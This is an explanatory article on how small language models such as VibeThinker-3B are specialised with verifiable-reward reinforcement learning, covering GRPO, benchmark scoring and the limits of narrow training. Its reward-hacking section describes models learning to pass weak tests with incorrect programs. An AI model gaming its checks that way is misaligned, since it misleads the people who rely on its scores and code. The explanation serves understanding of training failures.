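# Narrow reinforcement-learning specialisation of small language models: why they match far larger models on chosen tasks and fail off them

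## Small models, reward-based training and how results are scored

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes a probability for each token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. It writes by drawing a token according to those probabilities, adding it to the text and repeating the process. Small language models have up to about 14 billion parameters (the network's adjustable numbers), though some researchers reserve the name for models with 3 billion or fewer. In the past few years, developers have specialised such models with reinforcement learning. The model attempts problems whose answers a program can check, and training makes successful attempts more likely. Some of the resulting models score as well as models hundreds of times their size on competition mathematics and short programming problems, but they often do much worse on other work.

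VibeThinker-3B, a 3-billion-parameter model which the Chinese social-media company Sina Weibo released in June 2026, reportedly matches a far larger model in mathematics but trails it in science. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) report in *VibeThinker-3B* that it scored 94.3% on the 2026 AIME, an American school mathematics competition, against 94.2% for the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek V3.2. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, they report 70.2% against DeepSeek's 82.4%. Interpreting these figures requires knowing how developers train such models and how each test is scored.

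### From parameters to a chain of thought

A dense model uses every parameter to compute every token. Many large models instead contain many parallel blocks, called experts, and route each token through only a few of them, so they have far fewer active parameters than total parameters. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B-A22B, for example, has 235 billion parameters in total and 22 billion active. The dense VibeThinker-3B is about 78 times smaller than that model by total parameters but only about seven times smaller by active parameters. The total determines how much memory a model occupies, and the active count determines how much computation each token requires. Claims that a small model matches one "hundreds of times larger" generally compare total parameters.

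Training begins with pretraining, in which the network learns to predict the next token across a very large body of text. This produces a base model, which can continue text but hasn't been trained specifically to answer questions. Specialisation can start at this stage. Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeekMath*, took a 7-billion-parameter model already trained on program code and pretrained it on another 500 billion tokens, 56% of them from mathematical web pages. Before any further training, it solved 36.2% of MATH, a collection of competition problems, compared with 33.6% for Google's 540-billion-parameter Minerva. A small model can therefore gain much of its mathematical ability from pretraining, before any reward-based training.

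In the next stage, supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers supply questions with example answers, and training raises the probability of each token of the example, given the question and the tokens before it. Training treats every example as correct and gives every token the same weight. Distillation is SFT on answers from another model, called the teacher, which is usually stronger. It makes it harder to tell what a small model can achieve by itself, because some of the small model's methods may come from a large one.

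Most of these example answers include a chain of thought, the reasoning text that a model writes before its final answer. A network does a roughly fixed amount of computation per token, so writing out the steps gives a model more computation for the problem and lets it refer back to intermediate results. These texts have grown very long. Shao and colleagues capped answers at 1,024 tokens during reinforcement learning in 2024, while Xu and colleagues trained their model with a window of 64,000. By a crude estimate (active parameters times tokens), a 3-billion-parameter model that writes 30,000 tokens does about four times as much computation as one with 22 billion active parameters that writes 1,000.

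### One step of training on checked answers

*Tülu 3*, a 2024 report on open methods for training models after pretraining, introduced the name reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). Earlier reinforcement learning on language models relied on a reward model, a second network trained to predict which answers people prefer. *Tülu 3* replaced it with a verification function. For a mathematics problem, the function extracted the final answer and compared it with the known one. For an instruction such as a word limit, it ran a small program to check that the answer complied. A correct answer earned 10 points and any other answer earned 0, whereas later work mostly uses 1 and 0.

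The most common algorithm for RLVR is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). Its predecessor, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), needs an additional network, often as large as the model, to estimate how much reward to expect. GRPO gets that estimate by having the model answer the same problem several times. Shao and colleagues, who devised GRPO, scored answers with a learned reward model, and others later used the algorithm with automatic checks.

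A step starts with one problem and a group of *G* answers, which the model produces by random sampling, so that they differ. Shao and colleagues used 64 per problem. The checker then gives each answer *i* a reward $r_i$. From the rewards the algorithm computes their mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, and from these each answer's advantage, its standing relative to the rest of the group:

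$$A_i = \frac{r_i-\mu}{\sigma}$$

Suppose the model answers a problem eight times and gets it right twice. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. Each right answer has an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433, about +1.73, and each wrong one has (0 − 0.25)/0.433, about −0.58. The standard deviation formula here divides by the group size, as in *Klear-Reasoner* (2025). Software that divides by one less than the group size gives +1.62 and −0.54.

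If all eight answers are right, or all eight wrong, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. (The denominator is also zero, so *OR Else* (2026) adds a small constant to it.) If only one answer is right, its advantage is about +2.65. GRPO therefore pushes the model hardest towards rare successes. When every answer is wrong, sampling more helps only if a new one is right. Before each phase of reinforcement learning, Xu and colleagues accordingly removed problems that their model always or never solved.

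The last part of the step updates the parameters, raising the probability of the tokens in answers with positive advantages and lowering it for the others. The update follows the slope of this objective:

$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i}\frac{1}{L_i}\sum_{t}\Big(\min\big(\rho_{i,t}A_i,\ \bar\rho_{i,t}A_i\big)-\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\Big)\Big]$$

The sums run over the *G* answers and over the tokens *t* of each. Here $L_i$ is the length of answer *i* in tokens, $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a frozen reference copy, usually the model after supervised fine-tuning. The ratio $\rho_{i,t}$ is the probability the updated model assigns to token *t*, divided by the probability the model assigned to it when generating the answer. The barred ratio $\bar\rho_{i,t}$ is the same ratio clipped to between 1 − ε and 1 + ε,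 which limits how much a single group of answers can change the model. For example, if ε = 0.2 and a token originally had a probability of 0.10, the objective stops rewarding increases at 0.12 when the answer is right, and stops rewarding decreases at 0.08 when it is wrong.

Every token in an answer receives the same advantage, since the check covers only the end result. A chain of thought that reaches the right integer despite a false step therefore gets full credit, while a slip in the last line of a sound derivation makes training lower the probability of every token in it. Shao and colleagues also tried scoring each reasoning step separately, but this requires another model to judge the steps, and that model makes errors too.

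The final term of the objective holds the model near its starting point. KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution over outputs lies from another:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_y P(y)\log\frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}$$

KL divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. If the reference model gives two outputs equal probability and the trained model gives one of them 0.9 and the other 0.1, the divergence of the trained model from the reference is 0.37 in natural logarithms. Measured in the other direction it is 0.51, so KL divergence is not a true distance, which would be the same both ways. The coefficient β sets how strongly training penalises divergence from the reference model.

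In the *Tulu 3* experiments, a lower β let the model drift further, and further drift usually went with a lower average score across all the evaluations, with one exception. RLVR improved test scores on each of the three tasks it targeted but did not reliably raise the overall average. Some developers nonetheless leave out the KL term, as in *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026) and VibeThinker-3B's variant of GRPO. The VibeThinker-3B variant also gives more weight to problems that the model solves about half the time.

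### Reward hacking

Reward hacking is behaviour that earns the reward without accomplishing the task the reward was designed to measure. It can happen with a learned reward model because bad text can still score well. Automatic verification removes that problem, but *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) points out that wrong solutions can still pass the check, for example programs that exploit weak test cases. Suppose the tests for a sorting problem contain only short lists. A program that fails on long lists earns the same reward as a correct one, and the update makes similar programs more likely. This doesn't require any intention to cheat, only that the model produces such programs by chance often enough for training to reinforce them.

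Checkers also make mistakes in the opposite direction. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes false positives, where the checker accepts an incorrect answer, from false negatives, where it rejects a correct one. A checker that expects "1/2" and rejects "0.5" would produce a false negative. False positives leave room for reward hacking, while false negatives teach the model to avoid correct work or to settle into notation the checker recognises.

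### pass@1 and pass@k

Because models sample their answers at random, the same model can solve a problem on one attempt and fail it on the next. Pass@1 is the chance that one attempt is right, averaged over the problems in a test. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of *k* attempts is right. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, gave the usual way to estimate it. For each problem, generate *n* answers, with *n* at least as large as *k*, count the *c* correct ones, and compute

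$$\text{pass@}k = 1-\frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

before averaging over all problems. The fraction is the probability that *k* answers, picked at random from the *n*, include no correct one. With 50 correct answers out of 200, pass@1 is 0.25 and pass@10 is about 0.948. The tempting shortcut, 1 − (1 − 0.25)¹⁰, gives 0.944; Chen and colleagues show that it is biased.

Pass@1 and pass@k can differ widely. Suppose one model always solves half the problems in a test and never solves the rest, while another solves every problem on half its attempts. Both have a pass@1 of 50%, but at ten attempts the first model still scores 50% and the second scores 99.9%. Researchers disagree about whether RLVR improves pass@k at large *k* or only turns occasional successes into regular ones.

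A high pass@k score is also useful only if someone can recognise the right answer among the *k*. Codex, Chen and colleagues' programming model, solved 28.8% of the problems in their test set with one attempt and 70.2% with a hundred, but a user without the tests would still have to find the working program. Majority voting avoids this difficulty by taking the most frequent final answer. With 64 attempts per problem, it raised the score of Shao and colleagues' trained model on MATH from 51.7% to 60.9%. They call the method self-consistency, a term that elsewhere describes how well a model's answers agree with one another. Voted scores are not comparable with pass@1 scores, even when a table lists them side by side.

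### What the four common tests contain

The American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) is a three-hour, 15-question exam for high scorers in two earlier contests. The Mathematical Association of America (MAA) sets the questions so that every answer is an integer from 0 to 999, and it awards one point per correct answer with no deduction for errors. There are two versions a year, which MAA's *2024 American Invitational Mathematics Exam (AIME) I & II* describes as different in content and equal in difficulty. AI developers commonly combine them into a 30-problem test and use a program to check only the final integers. Each problem is then worth 3.3 percentage points, so the 0.1-point gap between VibeThinker-3B and DeepSeek V3.2 is a small fraction of one problem. Xu and colleagues average 64 attempts per problem on AIME, which reduces the effect of chance in sampling, but the test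 still has only 30 problems.

LiveCodeBench (Jain, Han and colleagues, 2024) consists of programming-contest problems. It began with 511 problems from three competition websites, leaving out the hardest and those that accept several correct outputs. In the task that developers usually report, the model reads a problem statement with a few sample inputs and outputs, then writes a program. The program counts as correct only if it passes every hidden test, and there are about 17 per problem. Each problem has a release date, so testers can use only those released after a model's training data ends.

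GPQA-Diamond has 198 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Each has four options, so guessing yields 25%, and answers are marked by comparing the chosen option with the key. According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), the benchmark's compilers kept only questions that two independent experts answered correctly and most skilled non-experts got wrong. On the larger set these questions come from, non-experts scored only 34%, despite spending more than half an hour on average with free use of the web.

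IFEval tests whether a model follows explicit instructions. Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models*, wrote 541 prompts using 25 types of instruction that a program can check, such as a minimum word count, a forbidden word or a reply entirely in capitals. Under strict scoring, a response must pass as written, while loose scoring also accepts one that passes after, say, its opening line or some formatting marks are removed. Scores also depend on whether they count single instructions or whole prompts. GPT-4 followed 83.6% of the instructions but satisfied every instruction in only 76.9% of the prompts. None of these scores measures quality, so a bad 450-word essay meets a 400-word minimum just as well as a good one.

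### How far a test lies from the training

Distribution shift is a difference between the inputs a model was trained on and those it receives in use. The shift can be small or large, and the word "generalisation" refers to performance under any degree of it.

The mildest shift is to new problems of a kind the model trained on. Xu and colleagues ran VibeThinker-3B on LeetCode contests held between 25 April and 31 May 2026, where 123 of its 128 submitted programs passed, and they present the result as out-of-distribution generalisation. Using recent problems protects against contamination, meaning test problems or their answers in the training data. But the model had trained at length on programming problems with automatic tests, and the contest problems had much the same format and were marked the same way. The result is therefore good evidence that the model did not simply memorise old solutions,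 but little evidence of how it would do on other kinds of work. A test is off-task only if its inputs are unlike those that the specialised training rewarded, not merely new.

A larger shift comes from altering a familiar problem or making it harder, for example by adding an irrelevant sentence, requiring an unusual answer format or doubling the number of steps. In the experiments in *DIAL* (2026), which presents a method for steering how closely models follow instructions, the training data includes IFEval's instruction types but not those of a newer test, IFBench. IFBench therefore tests the same activity with new constraints. A lower score on IFBench may simply mean that it is harder for all models. VibeThinker-3B drops from 93.4% on IFEval to 74.5% on IFBench, but DeepSeek V3.2 drops further, from 92.6% to 60.7%.

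The largest shift is to a different kind of task, as when a model specialised in problems with one checkable answer has to keep up a long conversation, recall an obscure fact or operate unfamiliar software. Whether a test counts as off-task depends on the model's training. IFEval would be off-task for a model trained only on mathematics, but not for the *Tulu 3* models, which trained on IFEval's own catalogue of constraints, or for VibeThinker-3B, whose final stage of training rewarded correct formats, item counts and keywords. Published labels can be misleading. Shao and colleagues count every test other than GSM8K (a set of school word problems) and MATH as out-of-domain, including CMATH, a set of school mathematics problems in Chinese on which they report a rise from 84.6% to 88.8% after reinforcement learning.

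## What small specialised models have scored and how they were trained

### From DeepSeek's distilled model to VibeThinker-1.5B

VibeThinker-3B followed about a year and a half of work on small reasoning models, much of which built on one release by the Chinese company DeepSeek. In January 2025 DeepSeek published R1, a 671-billion-parameter reasoning model, together with several small models trained only by distillation, which means they learned to imitate R1's answers. *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Small LLMs* (Dang and Ngo, 2025) reports that the smallest, with 1.5 billion parameters, scored 28.8% on the 2024 AIME, while Meta's Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, a general model with 70 billion parameters, scored 16.7%.

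Early in 2025 Luo, Tan and colleagues applied reinforcement learning to the distilled model, using about 40,000 mathematics problems and 3,800 hours on Nvidia A100 processors, which they priced at $4,500. Their model, DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview, reached 43.1% on the 2024 AIME, compared with the 40.0% they list for o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model. To save computation they started with a low limit on answer length and raised it in stages. According to the model card, *DeepScaleR 1.5B Preview*, the score under the first limit began at 22.9%, below the model's usual 28.8%, presumably because the limit cut some answers off. It rose to 33% during that stage and to 43% under a limit of 16,000 tokens. A last stage at 24,000 tokens also ended at 43%.

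Dang and Ngo trained the same starting model on a far smaller budget. They ran GRPO for 24 hours on four Nvidia A40 processors, at an estimated cost of $42, with 7,000 mathematics problems and six attempts at each. Their two best-known results, 80.0% on AMC23 (40 problems from an easier contest) and 46.7% on the 2024 AIME, come from different versions of the model. Open-RS2 scored 80.0% on AMC23 but 30.0% on the AIME, while Open-RS3 scored 72.5% and 46.7%. Each score corresponds to a whole number of problems (46.7% of the AIME's 30 is 14), which is consistent with a single attempt per problem. With one attempt at each of 30 problems, the standard error is about nine percentage points. The average over five mathematics tests, which varies less by chance, was 55.7% for Open-RS2 and 56.3% for Open-RS3, compared with 48.9% for the starting model and 57.0% for DeepScaleR.

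Both versions come from the 50th training step. After 150 to 200 steps, the scores fell and the model began to mix languages in its answers. Dang and Ngo attribute this partly to their limit of about 3,600 tokens per answer, which was too short for the hardest problems, and partly to the multilingual model they started from.

In April 2025, some of DeepScaleR's developers applied the approach to programming with DeepCoder-14B. They started from DeepSeek's distilled 14-billion-parameter model and rewarded it for writing programs that passed the tests.

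Sina Weibo released VibeThinker-1.5B in November 2025. In *Tiny Model, Big Logic*, Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) started from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a base model pretrained mainly on mathematical data, and trained it with their own distillation and then reinforcement learning. Training raised its score from 6.7% to 80.3% on the 2024 AIME, from 4.3% to 74.4% on the 2025 AIME, and from 0.6% to 50.4% on HMMT25, the 2025 Harvard–MIT Mathematics Tournament. DeepSeek's R1 scored 79.8%, 70.0% and 41.7% on the same three tests.

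The low starting scores exaggerate the improvement somewhat, because a base model hasn't learned to answer questions in the form a test requires. On GPQA-Diamond, this base model scored 16.4%, worse than random guessing. On MATH-500, an easier set of competition problems, it already solved 58.5%.

Outside mathematics the small model scored lower than R1, with 55.9% to R1's 65.9% on an earlier edition of LiveCodeBench and 46.7% to 71.5% on GPQA-Diamond. On the model card, *VibeThinker-1.5B*, Weibo recommends the model for competition mathematics and algorithmic programming and advises against other uses.

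Xu and colleagues put the cost of training VibeThinker-1.5B at $7,800, for 3,900 hours on Nvidia H800 processors at $2 an hour. They put the equivalent stages of R1's training at $294,000. These figures omit the cost of pretraining, which Alibaba had already paid for. For models that started from DeepSeek's release, such figures also omit the cost of training R1 and generating its answers. Estimates also depend on the assumed rental price. Dang and Ngo, for example, estimate $3,629 for DeepScaleR, while its developers say $4,500.

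### VibeThinker-3B's scores

For VibeThinker-3B, Weibo doubled the number of parameters and switched to another Alibaba base model, Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, which specialises in code. The table below compares it with Qwen3.5-4B, a general-purpose Alibaba model of similar size, and with three of the largest openly available Chinese models. Every model in the table scores much lower on OJBench, a set of competition programming problems, than on LiveCodeBench. Xu and colleagues measured VibeThinker-3B themselves and took the other models' scores from published reports and leaderboards. All figures are percentages.

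| Test | VibeThinker-3B (3B) | Qwen3.5-4B (4B) | DeepSeek V3.2 (671B) | Kimi K2.5 (1T) | GLM-5 (744B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME26 | 94.3 | 84.0 | 94.2 | 93.3 | 95.8 |
| HMMT25 | 89.3 | 73.8 | 90.2 | 95.4 | 97.9 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | 80.2 | 62.0 | 80.8 | 85.0 | 85.5 |
| OJBench | 38.6 | 23.5 | 48.4 | 54.7 | 55.0 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 70.2 | 76.2 | 82.4 | 87.6 | 86.0 |
| IFEval | 93.4 | 89.8 | 92.6 | 93.9 | 92.6 |

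VibeThinker-3B matches the three large models more closely on some tests than on others. On the AIME, all four score within 2.5 points of one another, which is less than one problem in 30. On HMMT25 and LiveCodeBench, VibeThinker-3B comes within a point of DeepSeek V3.2 but trails Kimi K2.5 and GLM-5 by roughly five to nine points. On OJBench, a harder programming test than LiveCodeBench, it trails DeepSeek by ten points and the other two by sixteen, even though its training had a reliable check for programming.

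Qwen3.5-4B scores six points higher than VibeThinker-3B on GPQA-Diamond and up to 18 points lower on everything else in the table. Small size alone can't explain all of VibeThinker-3B's weakness in science, since Qwen3.5-4B has only a third more parameters. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of specialisation either, because the two models also differ in pretraining. VibeThinker-3B's base model is from an older generation and leans towards code.

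None of these tests requires a model to operate software. Xu and colleagues say on the model card that they did not train VibeThinker-3B on tool calls or on agent-style programming, where a model works through a project by running commands, and they advise against using it for either. They also suggest that larger general models may be better for broad knowledge questions. WeiboAI adds, in a reply to a user's bug report (*Thought process Bug In LM-Studio*), that the model works only in thinking mode, where it always writes a chain of thought before answering.

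### Example answers from larger models

Raschka points out in *VibeThinker-3B and the Strength of Post-Training* that VibeThinker-3B keeps the standard Qwen2 structure, with 36 layers. Whatever sets its scores apart from those of other models its size must therefore come from the base model or the later training, which begins with supervised fine-tuning.

Xu and colleagues collected existing mathematics questions with credible final answers or worked solutions, and programming problems with reliable tests. They created more problems by rewriting these, for instance by combining concepts or changing the constraints. A rewritten question has no known answer, so they had "strong teacher models", which they don't name, attempt each one several times and took the most common answer as correct. If the teachers share a mistake, the wrong answer becomes the label, and a later check against that label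 will not detect the error.

For mathematics, code and science, the teachers then supplied several complete chains of thought per question, so that the small model would see different ways of solving the same problem. The set also included general conversation and instruction following. Xu and colleagues filtered it at three levels:

- They removed repetitive text and any example that shared word sequences with the test sets.
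- Language models screened out questions that were incomplete or illogical.
- They discarded chains of thought that led to wrong answers, failed programs or plainly invalid steps, using answer checks, program runs and majority votes among language models.

Fine-tuning on this material had two stages. The first made five passes over the whole filtered set, and the second made two passes over a much harder subset. To select that subset, Xu and colleagues dropped every chain of thought shorter than 5,000 tokens. They then had the model's predecessor, VibeThinker-1.5B, attempt each remaining problem eight times and kept only the problems it got wrong at least six times.

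During fine-tuning Xu and colleagues regularly saved checkpoints, which are copies of the parameters at one moment. Developers usually keep the checkpoint with the best pass@1 or the lowest error on held-out examples. Xu and colleagues instead tested checkpoints on a separate set of problems for each domain and kept the one with the best pass@k in each. They then merged the chosen checkpoints into a single model by combining their parameters:

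$$M_{\text{merged}}=\sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i M_i,\qquad \sum_i w_i=1$$

$M_i$ stands for the parameters of the checkpoint chosen for domain *i*. VibeThinker-1.5B had four domains (algebra, geometry, calculus and statistics), each weighted one quarter. A parameter with the values 0.10, 0.12, 0.08 and 0.14 in the four checkpoints would become 0.11.

Xu and colleagues preferred pass@k because GRPO needs at least one success per group. A model that solves more problems at least occasionally gives reinforcement learning more to learn from, even if it solves fewer of them reliably. They call this the Spectrum-to-Signal Principle, in which fine-tuning should produce a wide range of solutions and reinforcement learning should then make the correct ones more frequent. In the 1.5B report, they say that merging raised pass@1 as well as pass@k.

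### Weighting problems by difficulty

The reinforcement-learning algorithm for both VibeThinker models is MaxEnt-Guided Policy Optimization (MGPO). It is GRPO with an extra weight on each problem, which depends on the share *p* of the group's attempts that are right:

$$w=\exp(-\gamma D),\qquad D=p\ln\frac{p}{0.5}+(1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{0.5}$$

*D* is the KL divergence between the model's split of right and wrong attempts and an even split. The coefficient γ sets how quickly the weight *w* falls as *D* grows. MGPO multiplies every advantage in the group by *w*, so a problem that the model solves half the time has full weight and other problems have less.

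Take a problem that the model gets right on two of eight attempts. Then *p* is 0.25 and

$$D=0.25\ln 0.5+0.75\ln 1.5\approx 0.131$$

Neither VibeThinker report gives a value for γ. If γ is 1, the weight is exp(−0.131), or about 0.88, and the advantage of each right answer falls from +1.73 to +1.52. The choice of γ turns out to matter a good deal, as the advantage of a right answer in three different groups shows:

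| Right attempts out of 8 | GRPO | MGPO, γ = 1 | MGPO, γ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.65 | 1.93 | 0.54 |
| 2 | 1.73 | 1.52 | 0.90 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

GRPO gives more weight to rare successes than to common ones. With γ at 1, MGPO reduces this difference but keeps it. With γ at 5, MGPO reverses it, so a lone success gets about half as much weight as a success on a problem the model solves half the time. Without the value of γ, an outsider can't tell which of these happened in Weibo's training.

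### Mathematics, then code, then science

Xu and colleagues trained VibeThinker-3B on mathematics, then code, then science. The training checked the final answer in mathematics, ran code against tests in a sandbox (an isolated environment for running programs), and compared the model's science answer or chosen option with the key. Because the science stage rewarded choosing the right option, the model's lower score on GPQA-Diamond is unlikely to come from unfamiliarity with the multiple-choice format.

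DeepScaleR and VibeThinker-1.5B both began training with a tight limit on answer length and relaxed it later. When Xu and colleagues tried this on the 3B model, the early limit damaged its long reasoning, and raising the limit later did not fully repair the damage. They suggest that the limit had helped the earlier model by cutting off poor reasoning, but that it mostly cut off good reasoning in the 3B model, which had learned from cleaner examples. They therefore allowed 64,000 tokens from the start.

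Training could also become unstable because developers usually generate answers with fast software and compute the updates with different software, and the two assign slightly different probabilities to the same token. This mismatch grew as the fast software became more heavily optimised, and it could make training collapse. To limit this, Xu and colleagues kept every stage on-policy, meaning the model learned only from answers produced by its current version.

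After the main mathematics stage came a further stage to shorten the answers, which they call Long2Short. It changes the reward of correct answers only. For a correct answer of length $L_i$, let $s_i = 1/L_i$, and let $\bar s$ be the mean of these values over the set *C* of correct answers in the group. The new reward is

$$r_i'=r_i+0.2\cdot\frac{s_i-\bar s}{\max_{j\in C}|s_j-\bar s|}$$

Suppose three answers are correct, with lengths of 10,000, 20,000 and 40,000 tokens. Their rewards change from 1 each to 1.20, 0.96 and 0.84. The group's mean reward stays the same, and even the longest correct answer still earns far more than a wrong one. As a side effect, the model now learns from groups in which every attempt is correct, because the rewards within each group differ and training favours the shorter solutions. Xu and colleagues say the aim is to save tokens without losing accuracy, but they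 do not report how many tokens the stage saved.

### Self-distillation and instruction training

Raschka points out that when a model is trained on one domain after another, a later checkpoint can lose useful behaviour that an earlier stage produced. The next step in the pipeline addresses this. Xu and colleagues collected solutions from the checkpoints of the mathematics, code and science stages, discarded the incorrect ones, and trained a single model to imitate the rest. They call this offline self-distillation because the teachers are earlier versions of the model itself.

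They did not use every correct solution. For each one they computed how poorly the model in training, the student, predicted it:

$$S=-\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|}\ln \pi_{\text{student}}(y_t\mid q,\,y_{<t})$$

Here *q* is the question and $|y|$ is the number of tokens in the solution *y*. The score is 0.11 if the student gives every token a probability of 0.9, and 0.69 if it gives every token 0.5. A high score marks a correct solution that the student would be unlikely to write. But very high scores tend to come from formatting errors or odd text, so Xu and colleagues chose mainly from the middle and upper part of the range. They compared each solution only with others of similar length in the same domain.

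Because of this step, the released model is only partly a product of reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning found the solutions or made them more frequent, but the released model learned at least some of them by imitation.

The final stage, Instruct RL, returned to reinforcement learning for instructions and ordinary requests, using both verifiable and learned rewards. Small programs checked any explicit constraints in a request. For open-ended requests, a learned reward model scored helpfulness, coherence, adherence to the instruction and redundancy against written criteria.

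Judging by the IFEval scores, this stage seems to have made a difference, although Xu and colleagues do not report the score before it. They list two 7-billion-parameter reasoning models that do well in mathematics but follow instructions poorly. Nvidia's OpenReasoning-Nemotron scores 80.2% on AIME26 and 44.0% on IFEval, and Xiaomi's MiMo-7B-RL scores 76.0% and 59.7%. VibeThinker-3B scores 94.3% and 93.4%. A small model can therefore be strong in mathematics and still follow simple instructions, at least when developers train it for both.

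### Claim-level reliability assessment

Xu and colleagues also report a second set of scores, which they obtained by spending more computation on each problem without changing the model. Their method, claim-level reliability assessment (CLR), is a form of weighted voting. The model writes 32 solutions to a problem and extracts from each one five claims on which the solution depends, along with the final answer. The same model then tries to confirm or refute each claim and gives it a verdict *v* of 1 or 0. The weight of solution *k* is

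$$r_k=\left(\frac{1}{5}\sum_{m=1}^{5}v_{k,m}\right)^{5}$$

A solution with all five claims upheld has a weight of 1. With four upheld, the weight falls to 0.8⁵, or about 0.33, and with three it falls to 0.6⁵, or about 0.08. CLR adds up the weights behind each final answer and selects the answer with the largest total. Suppose 20 solutions give the answer 112 with four claims upheld in each, and 12 give 118 with all five upheld. Majority voting would select 112, but CLR selects 118 because its total weight is 12, compared with about 6.6 for 112.

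CLR raises the score on AIME26 from 94.3% to 97.1%, on HMMT25 from 89.3% to 95.4%, and on GPQA-Diamond from 70.2% to 72.9%. The HMMT25 score with CLR equals Kimi K2.5's score without it. Thirty-two attempts by a 3-billion-parameter model use more compute than four attempts of the same length by a model with 22 billion active parameters, by a rough estimate that multiplies active parameters by tokens. Checking the claims adds further compute. Raschka therefore keeps the CLR results separate from ordinary pass@1.

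It is also unclear how much the claim checks contribute. Xu and colleagues compare CLR with single attempts but not with majority voting over the same 32 solutions, which might have produced much of the gain. The same model makes and judges the claims, so it may well accept the kinds of mistakes it tends to make. The smaller gain on GPQA-Diamond would fit this, since rereading a claim doesn't supply a fact the model lacks.

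### What Weibo has not published

The 1.5B report gives a cost of $7,800. The 3B report gives no cost, and Raschka notes that it omits both the total GPU hours and a full breakdown of spending. The 1.5B figure is a poor guide to the 3B model's cost, because the 3B model has twice the parameters, a longer answer limit and several additional stages.

A more serious gap for explaining the scores is the lack of ablations, experiments that repeat the training with one part removed. Without them, as Raschka observes, we can't tell how much of the improvement came from MGPO, the shortening stage, self-distillation or the synthetic data. Xu and colleagues also don't report how the base model scored on these tests, or how the model scored after supervised fine-tuning and before reinforcement learning. The 94.3% on AIME26 could therefore come mostly from the unnamed teachers' solutions, or in large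 part from the model's own rewarded attempts.

The training data and the reinforcement-learning code are also unavailable. When asked on its model page to release them, WeiboAI replied that it had filtered and extended public datasets, and that it was considering a release but had no fixed timeline. Outsiders can download and test the finished model, but they can't retrain it with one stage left out.

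## The view that reasoning needs few parameters and knowledge needs many

Xu and colleagues explain VibeThinker-3B's uneven scores with what they call the Parametric Compression-Coverage Hypothesis. They argue that competition mathematics and programming depend on a few procedures: searching for a solution, checking it against the constraints, correcting errors and combining steps. The same procedures work on thousands of different problems, so training can compress them into a small network. Facts don't compress this way, because knowing when one university was founded doesn't help anyone work out when another was. A model has to store each date separately, so broad knowledge takes many parameters.

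If this view is right, a small model can match a large one when the problem supplies most of the information needed, but will fall behind when the answer depends on recall. Xu and colleagues inferred the hypothesis from their scores and did not test it experimentally. The best evidence for it comes from other researchers' work on how much a network can store and how much it can compute.

### How many facts a parameter holds

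Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured storage by training models from scratch on biographies of invented people. A program drew each person's birth date, birth city, university, major and employer at random, so a model could not infer one from another. The information in each biography is therefore easy to compute. With 67,200 possible birth dates, 200 cities, 300 universities, 100 majors and 263 employers, one person's attributes take

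$$\log_2 67{,}200+\log_2 200+\log_2 300+\log_2 100+\log_2 263\approx 46.6\ \text{bits}$$

Allen-Zhu and Li then used each model's accuracy to calculate how many bits it must have stored. After about 1,000 exposures to each fact, the models stored about 2 bits per parameter, across many model sizes and shapes and many kinds of data. After 100 exposures, they stored about 1 bit per parameter. At 2 bits per parameter, a 3-billion-parameter model can store 6 billion bits, enough for the attributes of roughly 125 million such people.

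This supports the claim that facts take up parameters in proportion to their number. It also means that 3 billion parameters can probably hold far more facts than a graduate science course contains. So a small model may lack a scientific fact because the fact appeared too rarely in its training data, or was mixed with too much other text, rather than because the model had no room for it. When Allen-Zhu and Li added seven tokens of junk text for every useful one, a model trained on each useful fact 100 times stored about one-twentieth as much useful information as one trained without the junk. Putting a marker before the useful text, much as a website's name might precede its articles, reduced the loss to a factor of two.

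The most extensive evidence on models trained on ordinary text comes from *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026), a preprint. Li tested 201 models on 1,400 factual questions, ranging from well known to very obscure. Among 93 open models with between 135 million and 1.6 trillion parameters, accuracy was about 16 percentage points higher with each tenfold increase in size. Newer models gained only 0.13 points a month over older ones of the same size, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. By contrast, Li cites an estimate that capability per parameter on reasoning tests doubles every three and a half months. If factual recall had followed the same trend, accuracy at a given size would have risen by about 1.3 points a month.

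That contrast fits the hypothesis well, but the way Li chose the questions exaggerates the effect of size. He sorted them by difficulty using six reference models of increasing size and dropped any that a smaller model got right but a larger one got wrong, which favours questions on which larger models do better. This selection does less to explain the flat trend over time, because that comparison allows for model size.

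Training experiments also give some support to this view. With a fixed computing budget, developers can train a large model on less text or a small one on more. *Compute Optimal Scaling of Skills* (2025) describes knowledge questions as "capacity-hungry", meaning they favour more parameters, and code as "data-hungry", meaning it favours more text. This pattern held in every knowledge and code test used, including those the researchers had set aside while forming the idea. However, the best model size also depended on the training text. For nearly all the knowledge tests, it increased when the text included a larger share of knowledge-rich material.

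### What a long chain of thought lets a small network compute

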